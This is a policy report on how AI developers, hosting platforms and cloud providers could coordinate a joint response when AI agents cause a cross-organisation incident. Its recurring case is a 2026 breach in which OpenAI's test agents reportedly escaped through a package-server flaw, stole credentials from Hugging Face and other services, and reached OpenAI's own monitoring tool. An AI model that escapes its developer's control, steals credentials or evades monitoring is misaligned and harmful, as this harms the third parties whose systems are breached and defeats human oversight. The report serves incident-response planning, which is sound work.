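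Gomez and colleagues propose that some events should require escalation even if no harm has followed: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and the developer's loss of control over a model. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that governments must report even a single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox. They consider escalation this early justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its effects. The Hugging Face breach clearly met the third condition, but it is debatable whether severe and irreversible harm was likely. Because these criteria were written for international escalation, companies could reasonably set a lower threshold for a telephone call.

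A low threshold means more false alarms, which Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns erode credibility and create pressure to relax the standard. One way to limit the damage is for the trigger to require only a short call, with more demanding duties depending on severity. The clause should also require signatories to count together incidents with the same root cause, such as OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the outage in early July.

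### Severity levels

The framework that Gomez and colleagues tested is a flowchart with eight criteria. An assessor first asks whether AI contributed to the incident and whether the law excludes the incident, as it may when military systems are involved. Events on the short list then go straight to the highest level. For the rest, the assessor considers related incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, and whether the damage is permanent. Finally, the assessor checks for near misses that reveal a weakness in other systems. The outcome is "escalate" (coordinate internationally), "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard".

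Of the ten incidents in the stress test, five came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard. The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. The results are less reassuring for three cases that other companies might well want to hear about. The framework discarded an alleged plot to use ricin and a case in which somebody failed to pass on a credible warning, and it gave only an alert to an autonomous agent that pursued its own aims.

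The team also found a fault in its five-point severity scale, which has no way to combine scores from different categories. Harm from faked intimate images and from chatbot conversations reached level 3 in several categories at once. Both cases were still escalated after the individual harms were grouped, which suggests that the assessors' judgement counted for more than the written descriptors.

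Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but they can be set too high. California's SB 53 uses figures such as 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in property damage. The EU's rules for financial firms use smaller ones, including 100,000 affected clients, €100,000 in losses and disruption lasting more than 24 hours. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted more than two days, so it would have passed the EU's 24-hour threshold without approaching California's figures.

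Responders rarely know such figures in the first hours. A workable clause would let any signatory set a provisional level and raise it, but allow only the incident lead to lower it. Some incidents will then receive more attention than they need, which is probably less harmful than giving a serious incident too little.

### Verified contacts

Each signatory should supply a phone number that somebody answers at any hour. It can list a duty desk, which is always staffed but may only take messages, or a named person, who is more likely to have authority to act but will sometimes be away. The clause can combine the two by requiring the desk to reach someone within, say, 30 minutes who can halt a test or isolate a server. A small company that cannot staff a rota could use an outside security firm, provided the firm has authority to act.

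The phone numbers also need to be protected from the intruder. In July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, so responders could not assume that internal channels were private. Signatories should keep a copy of the list outside their own networks and verify an unexpected caller by ringing back on the listed number. They should test the numbers about once a month, because people change jobs. Organisations that have not signed, such as the wiki's operators, need a public address they can write to, which the same desk should read.

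### Indicators to exchange at once

A clause could require signatories to send, within an hour or two of the trigger, the kinds of detail that produced the match in July (stolen credentials, server names and storage accounts), and the times of the activity and the network addresses involved. CISA's checklist includes similar details, such as how the reporting company detected the incident and which systems it affected.

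Sending everything to everyone gives the best chance of a match, because the company that recognises a server name may be one nobody suspected. It also increases the risk of a leak and may expose customers' data. Credentials are the most sensitive items to share. A company can send the *hash* of a stolen access key, a short fingerprint computed from the key, instead of the key itself. The service that issued the key can compute the same fingerprint and recognise it, but nobody can practically work back from the fingerprint to a long random key.

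Signatories may be reluctant to identify an unreleased model because its existence can be a commercial secret. The first message could describe the agents' behaviour and the infrastructure they used, which was enough to make the match in July. The incident lead could ask for the model's identity later if responders need it.

### Confidentiality markings

Security teams already label sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, which CISA's playbook uses. Red restricts a message to named recipients. Amber lets recipients share it within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves, and a stricter form limits sharing to the organisation. Green allows circulation in the wider security community, and clear allows publication.

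The labels have no legal force on their own, so the procedure should bind signatories to follow them. It should also set a default, because people forget to add labels during an emergency. Red encourages candour but can stop a company from warning others who may be affected, such as the four services besides Hugging Face where OpenAI's agents had entered accounts. Amber seems the better default for indicators, with red for customer data and unpublished models. The procedure could also let recipients warn an affected outsider without naming the source. Signatories should know before they write anything down that no label protects a document from a court order.

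### Evidence holds

An evidence hold requires signatories to copy files, logs and agents' written reasoning before deleting or repairing anything. It could begin automatically with the trigger or at the incident lead's request. An automatic hold is safer because the most useful logs may disappear before anyone has appointed a lead. But it costs more in storage, may preserve personal data for longer than necessary, and gives opposing lawyers more material to request. A 90-day hold that the lead could extend would limit these drawbacks. Cloud providers need separate wording because they may have to preserve a customer's rented machines without that customer's consent.

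The clause must also specify who may examine the evidence. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour, but Simon notes that the company could redact non-public information and allowed them only thirty word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the main model. Some restrictions may be justified, since the records could help others repeat the attack. Agreeing on them beforehand would prevent the company under investigation from setting them alone.

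### The incident lead

The procedures could name the affected developer as lead, since it can switch off its agents and understands them best. In the Hugging Face breach, though, this rule would have left the responders without a lead until 20 July. The first organisation to report could lead instead, but in that breach it was Hugging Face, which was rebuilding its own machines and had little capacity to direct anyone else. A government agency would be more neutral, but it might know less about the systems, and some companies would hesitate to tell it everything.

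The clause can change who leads as the incident progresses. The first organisation to activate the procedure leads until responders identify the source, and may hand over to a named deputy if it cannot cope. The organisation best able to stop the hazard then takes over containment. If that organisation also caused the incident, someone else should control the evidence and the list of agreed facts. Each handover takes time and can cause confusion, so the clause should specify a short statement that completes it.

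Signatories also have to decide what the lead may order. Most companies would probably let the lead set priorities, but no more than that. Simon goes further. Drawing on his earlier work on large cyberattacks against states, he calls for a designated coordinating authority and standing arrangements across public and private bodies. A contract can name a lead, but a company that ignores the lead risks only a breach-of-contract claim and its partners' anger.

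### Mutual aid

Signatories could lend one another analysts, computing power or access to AI models with fewer restrictions. The terms should cover who pays, who is liable for mistakes, what the visiting staff may see and when the lender may recall them. Rival developers will worry most about what visitors see. Lending tools is easier than lending people if the lender has already vetted the other signatories' responders.

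The lender must be free to refuse, because it may be under attack from the same agents. That makes mutual aid unreliable in the largest incidents. Including some organisations that use different models and cloud providers would reduce the risk of everyone needing help at once.

### Public statements

A joint statement avoids contradictions but takes time to agree on. Hugging Face warned its users on 16 July, four days before anyone knew where the attack had come from, and a rule requiring the other organisations' approval could have delayed that warning. Each signatory should therefore be free to warn its own users at any time, giving the others an hour or two of notice where possible. Any shared timeline they publish later should separate confirmed facts from inferences.

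OpenAI published its own rules on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected behaviour. *Misalignment* here means behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, so the rules can cover episodes that are not security breaches. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the process. Any employee may flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and place the case on one of three tracks:

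- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- cases needing a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within twelve
- complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify outsiders, which have no fixed deadline.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the third track. The framework thus has no deadline for the cases that matter most to other organisations. OpenAI could promise to notify the affected organisations within a day and publish the explanation later, since complex cases take longer to explain. OpenAI also decides for itself which cases to disclose. Simon points out that a framework one organisation sets for itself is not a standard that all affected organisations have adopted.

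OpenAI appears to accept this. *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in the Indian Express, reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. A joint procedure could adopt the two fixed deadlines and add one for notifying third parties.

### The review date

A procedure needs a date when the signatories must review it, and an owner who calls the meeting. The signatories could also make the procedure expire unless they renew it. This forces them to pay attention, but it could leave them without a procedure if negotiations drag on. A yearly review, with an extra one after each drill or shared incident, avoids that risk but depends more on the owner's persistence. The first review should come early because the law is still changing.

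### Reporting deadlines in law

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its Code of Practice sets fixed reporting deadlines for the companies that have signed it, including OpenAI. California and New York have their own incident-reporting laws.

| Law or code | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
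|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
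| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |

These deadlines would not have brought OpenAI and Hugging Face together sooner. Under the EU code, the period begins when a company learns that its model was involved, and OpenAI learned this on 20 July. None of these rules requires a developer to call the other companies affected. A joint procedure has to set its own deadlines in hours, and should require signatories to base their official reports on the same list of facts.

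Further rules may follow. In August OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its rules. The draft would also have overridden state laws on model development for three years, but a version published on 19 November would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff).

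### What rivals may agree under US antitrust law

A procedure between an AI developer and a hosting company raises few competition questions if they sell different things. Competing developers have to be more careful. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, outright and weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

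Exchanging a stolen password or a server name doesn't affect what either company sells, but an agreement to halt a release keeps a product off the market. A court could regard such an agreement as a restriction of output, even if the companies made it for safety reasons. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available and also one of the hardest to defend. Antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to delay its model.

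Official guidance reflects this difference. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers technical data such as indicators and defensive measures, and does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. A court may be persuaded by such guidance but does not have to follow it.

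The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection, because it exempts the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. However, Congress let the act lapse in autumn 2025 before briefly extending it, so signatories should confirm that it is in force and avoid relying on it alone. The exemption also applies only to exchanges made for a cybersecurity purpose. Information about a stolen credential clearly qualifies, but evidence that a model deceives its testers may not, and Felstead recommends an express provision for AI.

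The two agencies withdrew their broader guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. Companies can still ask the Department of Justice for a *business review*, in which the department gives its view of a specific proposal. A joint procedure would suit this route because the department could read the actual clauses. According to Mondaq, the department is considering new guidance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

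In September 2026 two leading developers took different positions on whether this was enough. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need a waiver to work together on safety. The three companies had already been talking for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

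Amodei and Lehane were partly talking about different things. Amodei's request concerned limits on pace. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks Lehane described appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a slowdown. Each position is plausible for its own subject. Some disagreement remains, because Business Today describes Anthropic's proposal as a limited waiver for coordinating on safety, and Lehane considered such a waiver unnecessary.

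*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit does not prove that the companies made an agreement, but it shows that the legal risk may include private suits even when the government does not act.

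Officials in Washington have so far shown little support for a broad antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the established companies, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Some smaller technology companies share the worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. A narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable reports that the proposal has become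 part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed in late November.

Competing developers can probably sign most of the clauses above without waiting for that bill. They should not share prices, customers or release plans, and should open the procedure to smaller companies on the same terms. A developer's promise to stop its own escaped agents is much safer than a promise by all developers to hold back their next models until the incident ends.

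### A registry of response plans

Even well-drafted procedures can fail to fit together. Suppose that a cloud provider's plan is to freeze rented machines when the developer asks, while the developer's plan is to ask once it has confirmed that its agents escaped. If only the cloud provider has the evidence of the escape, each will wait for the other. Mengesha's proposed Scenario Response Registry is meant to expose such gaps before an incident. It would work in four steps:

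1. An independent technical panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, each with specified potential harms.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans for these scenarios. A plan gives the threshold for action, the action itself and the resources set aside for it. All filings follow the same format and carry a date.
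3. The registry's staff compare the filings, point out gaps and overlaps, and suggest improvements.
4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The scenarios could be shared widely, while only the organisations concerned and the coordinating authority would see the plans. Restricting access would encourage frankness but make it hard for outsiders to judge how good the plans are. Developers would also need legal advice before filing a plan that depends on a rival's decision to stop releasing models.

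Mengesha assigns the registry to a public authority. An industry association could collect and compare plans, but it could not make a reluctant cloud provider file one or offer most of the rewards for good plans. Those rewards could include lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Companies might also post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own threshold was met.

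Companies may still resist. Mengesha observes that vague plans preserve bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and that a few organisations bear the costs of preparation while many benefit. The registry would also need ongoing funding and specialist staff to keep it current. It would not count as a standing body if it only maintained plans.

A smaller version could start without the authority. The signatories of a joint procedure could exchange if-then plans for two or three scenarios, and Mengesha suggests that transparency alone might improve coordination considerably. They would probably find the worst mismatches by reading one another's plans, though a company can file an impressive plan that its staff cannot carry out.

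## Running a joint drill and measuring it

A joint drill lets organisations that have signed a procedure find out whether their staff can carry it out. The drill may last only a few hours, but how much the organisations learn depends on the preparation.

### Objective, scenario and roles

Organisers start with an objective that an observer could see the players meet or miss, such as "two companies recognise a shared indicator within an hour". An objective like "improve coordination" is too vague to time. Organisers can also tell from a specific objective which facts to plant in the drill.

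Emergency and health professionals from Spain, France and Andorra jointly wrote the scenario, or invented incident, for a drill in April 2022, according to *Psychological first aid in a cross-border medical emergency drill*. They chose a stampede at a concert in Llívia, a Spanish town near the French border, because earlier safety assessments of large events had identified that risk. AI companies could similarly base scenarios on their own near misses. Writing the scenario jointly also prevents one company from choosing an incident that its systems happen to handle well. The people who write the scenario should not be tested in the drill, because they already know the answers.

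Players learn about the incident through timed messages. The organisers' script lists each message's time, recipient, content and expected response. If the players fall behind, the organisers can delay a message.

*The Race to Save Lives*, the account of the Israeli-Jordanian earthquake exercise, describes the participants' roles. Players carry out their regular duties. Controllers run the exercise, and some of them, called simulators, speak for organisations that are not taking part. Evaluators, or observers, record how the players perform. In that exercise, 22 students also acted as casualties; an AI drill would use prepared log files instead.

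Observers need a checklist and a clock, because players under pressure may misremember when they did things. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* describes an evaluation that combined such a checklist with interviews and with knowledge tests before and after the training. It also lists common barriers to practical exercises, including shortages of staff and money, weak coordination and unequal power. The last could be a problem in AI drills, where a small hosting company may hesitate to criticise a developer that is also its customer. A controller who works for neither company could ask the awkward questions instead.

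Organisers can start from CISA's (2024) manual for tabletop exercises in the information technology sector, which has blanks for the organisation's name, the date and the title. The template saves time on paperwork, but someone still has to write a scenario that fits the participants.

The after-action report should give each fault a specific correction, a person responsible and a deadline. An entry might read: "The storage service's duty desk could not suspend deletions without a lawyer. The head of operations will give the desk that authority by 1 March." The next report should begin with any corrections still outstanding. Health services often identify the same lessons repeatedly, from both exercises and real emergencies. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) take this as a sign that the services frequently fail to act on those lessons.

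### What a tabletop exercise can and cannot test

A tabletop exercise can reveal disagreements about a procedure in less time than a live drill, because participants can skip the hours of waiting and cover several stages of an incident in one morning. Skryabina and colleagues report that tabletops are particularly useful for introducing new plans, and that participants value the discussion and the contacts they make.

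An operational exercise runs in real time and under pressure. It takes more money and staff than a discussion exercise, but it has exposed errors that neither discussion nor normal work had revealed. The table compares the two types of exercise for a shared AI incident.

| Task | What a tabletop exercise can show | What only an operational exercise can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the right person | Whether each company knows who may halt a test | Whether that person answers on a Sunday night |
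| Match indicators | Whether the companies would agree to exchange server names | Whether analysts can find the name among thousands of log entries |
| Contain the agents | Whether staff agree on when to stop | Whether their tools stop every copy |
| Preserve evidence | Whether lawyers would permit a hold | Whether staff can copy the files before an automatic clean-up deletes them |
| Appoint an incident lead | Whether everyone reads the clause in the same way | Whether people follow the lead when they are busy and disagree |

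The usual advice is to hold a tabletop exercise first, so that companies can discover whether they interpret the trigger differently before they bring in their night staff. But a group that only holds tabletop exercises will know little about its tools, such as how long they take to find every running version of a model. In July 2026, OpenAI needed several days to do this for the models behind the attack.

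According to Skryabina and colleagues, NHS England requires hospitals to test their communications every six months and hold a tabletop exercise every year. Every three years, hospitals must also hold a live exercise and a command-post exercise, in which the people in charge practise coordinating from their control rooms. This sequence would suit AI companies, but three years is probably too long between live and command-post exercises, because the companies' models, tools and staff change so quickly.

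### Drills that AI organisations have held

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, and worked through a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. The participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Scale AI, as well as the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA's list does not name Anthropic, Google or Hugging Face, but they may have been among the "other leading technology firms" it includes.

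Clayton Romans, who helped to run CISA's partnership with industry, told Axios (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*) that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies, and the companies work out whom to contact in government. The exercise also aimed to establish a common vocabulary. Some AI companies were new to this work, and Romans told CyberScoop that CISA wanted to connect them with firms it had worked with for longer.

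Scale AI hosted the second exercise later that year. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft of the playbook that CISA published in January 2025, according to the agency's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two exercises. It was sensible to test the draft on people who would have to use it, and many written plans are never tested this way.

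The exercises still leave much unknown about how fast these organisations can respond. Both were tabletops, and CISA's page on the series gives their objectives and outcomes but no response times. OpenAI took part in 2024, yet its first contact with Hugging Face about the July 2026 breach was a customer enquiry. This suggests that introductions made at one meeting cannot replace a contact list that somebody maintains. It does not show that the exercise failed, because Hugging Face may not have been there and the scenario may have been quite different.

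The exercises reported in October 2026 had a narrower purpose. According to NDTV, which cites Axios, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers were considering scenarios such as a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, or an attacker finding new ways to misuse an available model. Much of the planning was about how the public and politicians would react. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that one focus was educating Congress after a major incident.

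A company may well need to prepare for hearings and angry customers, but doing so would not help it find the owner of a strange server name. OpenAI's exercises appear to be internal discussions, and neither account suggests that rival developers rehearse together.

There appears to be no public record of a joint drill between rival developers in 2025 or 2026, though companies may have held one privately or announced one that attracted little notice. The 2024 exercises brought together some competitors, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, but a government agency convened them. The electricity industry, by contrast, has a recurring exercise called GridEx.

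Governments have a similar gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that cross-border exercises and information exchange were a particularly evident weakness. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

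### A worked example: five organisations and four hours

The drill below, including its targets and results, is invented, but it divides the facts among organisations roughly as they were divided in July 2026. In the drill, agents under test have escaped through a flaw in a package server, which stores software for a developer's staff. They have taken over a customer's application at a cloud provider, stolen credentials from a hosting platform, and saved files in an account at a storage service.

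| Organisation | What its players know at the start | What they have to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | A test is producing odd scores, and staff closed an alert about its package server last week | Its agents are on the internet |
| Hosting platform | A stranger has used an employee's credential, and the logs contain an unfamiliar server name | The server belongs to the developer |
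| Cloud provider | One customer's application is using ten times its normal capacity | The application is attacking the hosting platform |
| Storage service | An account contains encoded messages and several access keys | The hosting platform issued the keys |
| Software supplier | The developer has reported a flaw in the package server | Agents used the flaw to escape |

The players can match indicators in more than one way. The hosting platform and the developer both have the server name in their records, and the storage service holds keys that the hosting platform can recognise. Each organisation also receives one unrelated alert, because otherwise players would assume that every oddity belonged to the same incident. The real responders in July had no reason to assume that.

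The four-hour drill has a 15-minute briefing, three hours of play and a 45-minute debrief. Players stay at their own desks and use their normal telephones. They search copies of logs in which the organisers have planted the traces, and the developer's staff use their real tools to stop a harmless dummy test. Every message carries the word "exercise", and anyone can end the drill with an agreed phrase if a real incident begins.

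| Minute of play | Recipient | Message | Response that observers look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hosting platform | Somebody is using a stolen employee credential | Activate the procedure and call the other signatories |
| 10 | Cloud provider | A customer's computing use has jumped | Compare network addresses with the hosting platform |
| 20 | Developer | A manager wants to ask the hosting platform whether the developer's data are safe | Send the question through the security team, with indicators |
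| 45 | Storage service | An automatic clean-up will delete the suspicious account at minute 75 | Suspend the deletion and copy the files |
| 60 | Hosting platform | A caller claiming to be the developer's security chief asks for the stolen keys | Ring back on the listed number |
| 90 | Developer | Intruders may be reading the company's internal chat | Move to a separate channel |
| 120 | Software supplier | Another customer reports the same flaw | Warn customers without naming the source |
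| 150 | Developer | A manager asks to restart the test | Apply the agreed conditions for restarting |

The manager's question at minute 20 recreates OpenAI's customer enquiry of 17 July. The impostor's message at minute 60 tests whether players verify a caller even when they are in a hurry. Simon notes that impersonation occurred on the agents' own message board in July until some of them began signing messages cryptographically, so false identities are realistic here.

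Observers start a clock at minute 0 and record a separate time for each of the four measures. The definitions need to be strict, so a voicemail does not count as contact and a suspicion does not count as a match.

| Measure | The clock stops when | Illustrative target | Invented result, announced run | Invented result, unannounced repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified contact | Someone with authority at each of the five organisations has joined the response through a listed number | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 80 minutes |
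| Agreed incident lead | All five organisations have recorded the same lead | 45 minutes | 40 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Evidence hold | All five have suspended deletions and begun copying | 60 minutes | 50 minutes | 104 minutes |
| Matched indicators | Two organisations confirm that the same trace is in both sets of records, and a controller agrees that it is genuine | 60 minutes | 100 minutes | 155 minutes |

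The organisers hold the repeat about three months later, on a Sunday, because several of the crucial alerts in 2026 came at weekends. A senior manager at each organisation knows the date and can cancel if a real incident is under way, but the duty staff do not know. The organisers change the names of the servers and accounts so that nobody can succeed by remembering the answer. In other fields, emergency drills often take place without notice, according to *Evaluation of emergency drills effectiveness*, which concerns Chinese disease-control staff.

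In the invented results, every time is longer in the repeat, but almost all of the extra delay came from reaching people on a Sunday. Once the players were all in touch, they needed 75 minutes to match indicators in both runs. Agreeing on a lead took 15 minutes after contact in the announced run and 12 in the repeat, and the evidence hold took 25 and 24.

Because of the delay, the files were lost when the storage service deleted the account at minute 75. A better rota, or a rule that lets the duty desk suspend deletions by itself, might have saved them, but neither would shorten the 75 minutes of matching. To speed up matching, the companies could agree on a common format for indicators and repeat the drill. If matching were still slow, they would have a better reason to consider a permanent analyst.

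Two runs are too few to support firm conclusions. The second run differs from the first in day, staff and amount of warning, and the companies may have corrected some faults in between. To check whether a correction worked, organisers should compare two unannounced runs held at a similar hour. They should also vary which organisation detects the incident first, or the players may learn to handle only one scenario.

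### Whether drills improve real responses

The largest body of evidence comes from research on health emergencies, but it covers how participants experience exercises much more than how they perform afterwards. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) searched four databases for research on designing better exercises. They found 15 studies that met their criteria among 353 search results and 86 studies from an earlier review. Ten of the 15 described a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to satisfy more than half of the items on a quality checklist.

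Chambers and colleagues were looking for good design practices, so their review cannot show that exercises don't work. But they describe research on how exercises affect performance in real emergencies as underdeveloped, resting mainly on a few studies of healthcare settings and first responders. Their advice includes choosing and training facilitators carefully, matching the evaluation method to the purpose of the exercise, and building in steps that lead to improvements. The advice is reasonable, but much of it comes from organisers' reflections on their own exercises.

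Participants usually approve of drills. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that a tabletop exercise had left them better prepared. People may sincerely feel better prepared after a day with helpful colleagues but respond no faster later. An AI company that measured its drills by such a survey could record a success even if nobody had found the shared server name.

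Exercises may also not find faults reliably. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers Asia, the Middle East and Africa, reports that countries credited joint exercises with improving their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. But participants rated the exercises lowest for identifying key gaps, and the paper cites other research that questions whether exercises adequately expose operational and logistical problems. This is a risk for the proposal to write procedures first and hire permanent staff where drills reveal a need, because if a drill misses a gap, the companies may wrongly conclude that they don't need staff to fill it.

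Large emergencies are too rare to provide much statistical evidence. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* says that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002 and had many anecdotes of improvement but little systematic data for comparing programmes. Shared AI incidents as large as the Hugging Face breach are also rare. Smaller events, such as one company finding another's stolen password in its logs, are probably more common. Companies could time their response to those events with the same four measures they use in a drill.

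The Israeli-Jordanian exercise measured performance directly. The team using social media found 21 of the 22 simulated casualties and the other team found 19, according to the original paper. The researchers describe this difference as significant, but the test they report concerns how quickly the teams found the casualties. A gap of two in 22 could easily arise by chance.

The difference in speed was larger. The social media team took 27.2 minutes on average to reach a casualty, compared with 40.0 minutes for the other team. The researchers calculated a p-value of 0.011, meaning a gap that large would be unlikely if the times in both groups followed the same pattern. But the calculation does not allow for the fact that there was only one team on each side, so one good searcher or a lucky choice of building could have affected many of a team's times at once.

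The organisers also sent the social media team information about possible locations through Facebook and Twitter, and gave it more when it interacted with them. Bystanders might well supply such information in a real earthquake, but the exercise partly compared a team that received extra clues with one that did not. It also did not compare teams that had rehearsed with teams that had not.

AI companies could make that missing comparison fairly cheaply. Many security teams work in shifts, so a company could choose half of its shifts at random to join a joint drill. A few months later, controllers could send all the shifts the same kind of unannounced alert and compare their response times. Staff would talk to one another, which would reduce the difference between the groups. A single company would also have few shifts to compare, but several companies could pool their results if they used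 the same definitions.

Skryabina and colleagues came closer to the comparison with a real emergency by surveying health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Almost all of the staff had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing in May. Two months before the bombing, Manchester had hosted a tabletop exercise with 108 participants and an operational exercise with 187 simulated casualties. Of the 86 people who answered the survey, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

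Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their personal training higher on average than those who had not, 3.61 against 3.06. This was the only clear difference among the 18 points compared, and it is unlikely to be due to chance even with that many comparisons. The two groups gave almost the same ratings to their own performance (4.06 and 3.94) and to their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 and 4.30). Staff who had not exercised rated communication inside and outside the organisation slightly higher, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

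Participants seemed to find the operational exercise more useful than the tabletop. Twenty-four of the 28 people who had attended the operational exercise said it made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop. The comparison is imperfect because eight people had attended both and the tabletop was mainly for commanders. Interviewees gave specific examples of the difference. One had learned to keep space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries, and others mentioned changes to the supply of blood.

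The findings come from people's accounts of their own work, and staff with something to say about the exercises may have been more willing to answer. The researchers therefore go too far in calling the findings strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. The similar ratings do not show that the exercises were useless either, because the benefits may have spread to staff who missed them. Participants reported that these colleagues benefited from working alongside those who had attended. If that happens at AI companies, training a few people on every shift could achieve much of what training everyone would, provided at least one of them is on duty when the call comes.

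## What happened when trained organisations faced real emergencies

The health staff whom Skryabina and colleagues surveyed rated their organisations' response to the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017 highly. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) was much more critical, because it examined how the police, ambulance and fire services worked together at the scene. The two judgements may both be correct, since the inquiry found that the draft plan for distributing casualties among hospitals worked well, but that many of the injured waited a long time before they left for hospital.

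An organisation can do its own part well while the joint response fails. In several emergencies, organisations relied on training, agreements or goodwill, and no permanent body was responsible for their joint response. Most of the organisations were themselves permanent, such as police forces and internet registries.

### The Manchester Arena bombing

In 2012 the British government set up the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme (JESIP), which gave the police, fire and ambulance services a common doctrine and trained them to use it. Under JESIP, their commanders should meet at one place near the scene, and stay in close contact until they can meet. They should also share what they know about the dangers before deciding whether to send people in.

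The problem JESIP addressed was decades old. *The psychology of interoperability*, a review of research on joint working, describes a 2013 report by Pollock on 32 major incidents from the 1980s to the 2000s. Pollock found that the services had repeatedly failed to work together. Common causes included inadequate training, poor communication, weak leadership and a failure to learn from earlier emergencies. Publishing a lesson had often not been enough to change what responders did. The report cannot be used to estimate how often joint working fails, because emergencies that go smoothly rarely lead to an inquiry.

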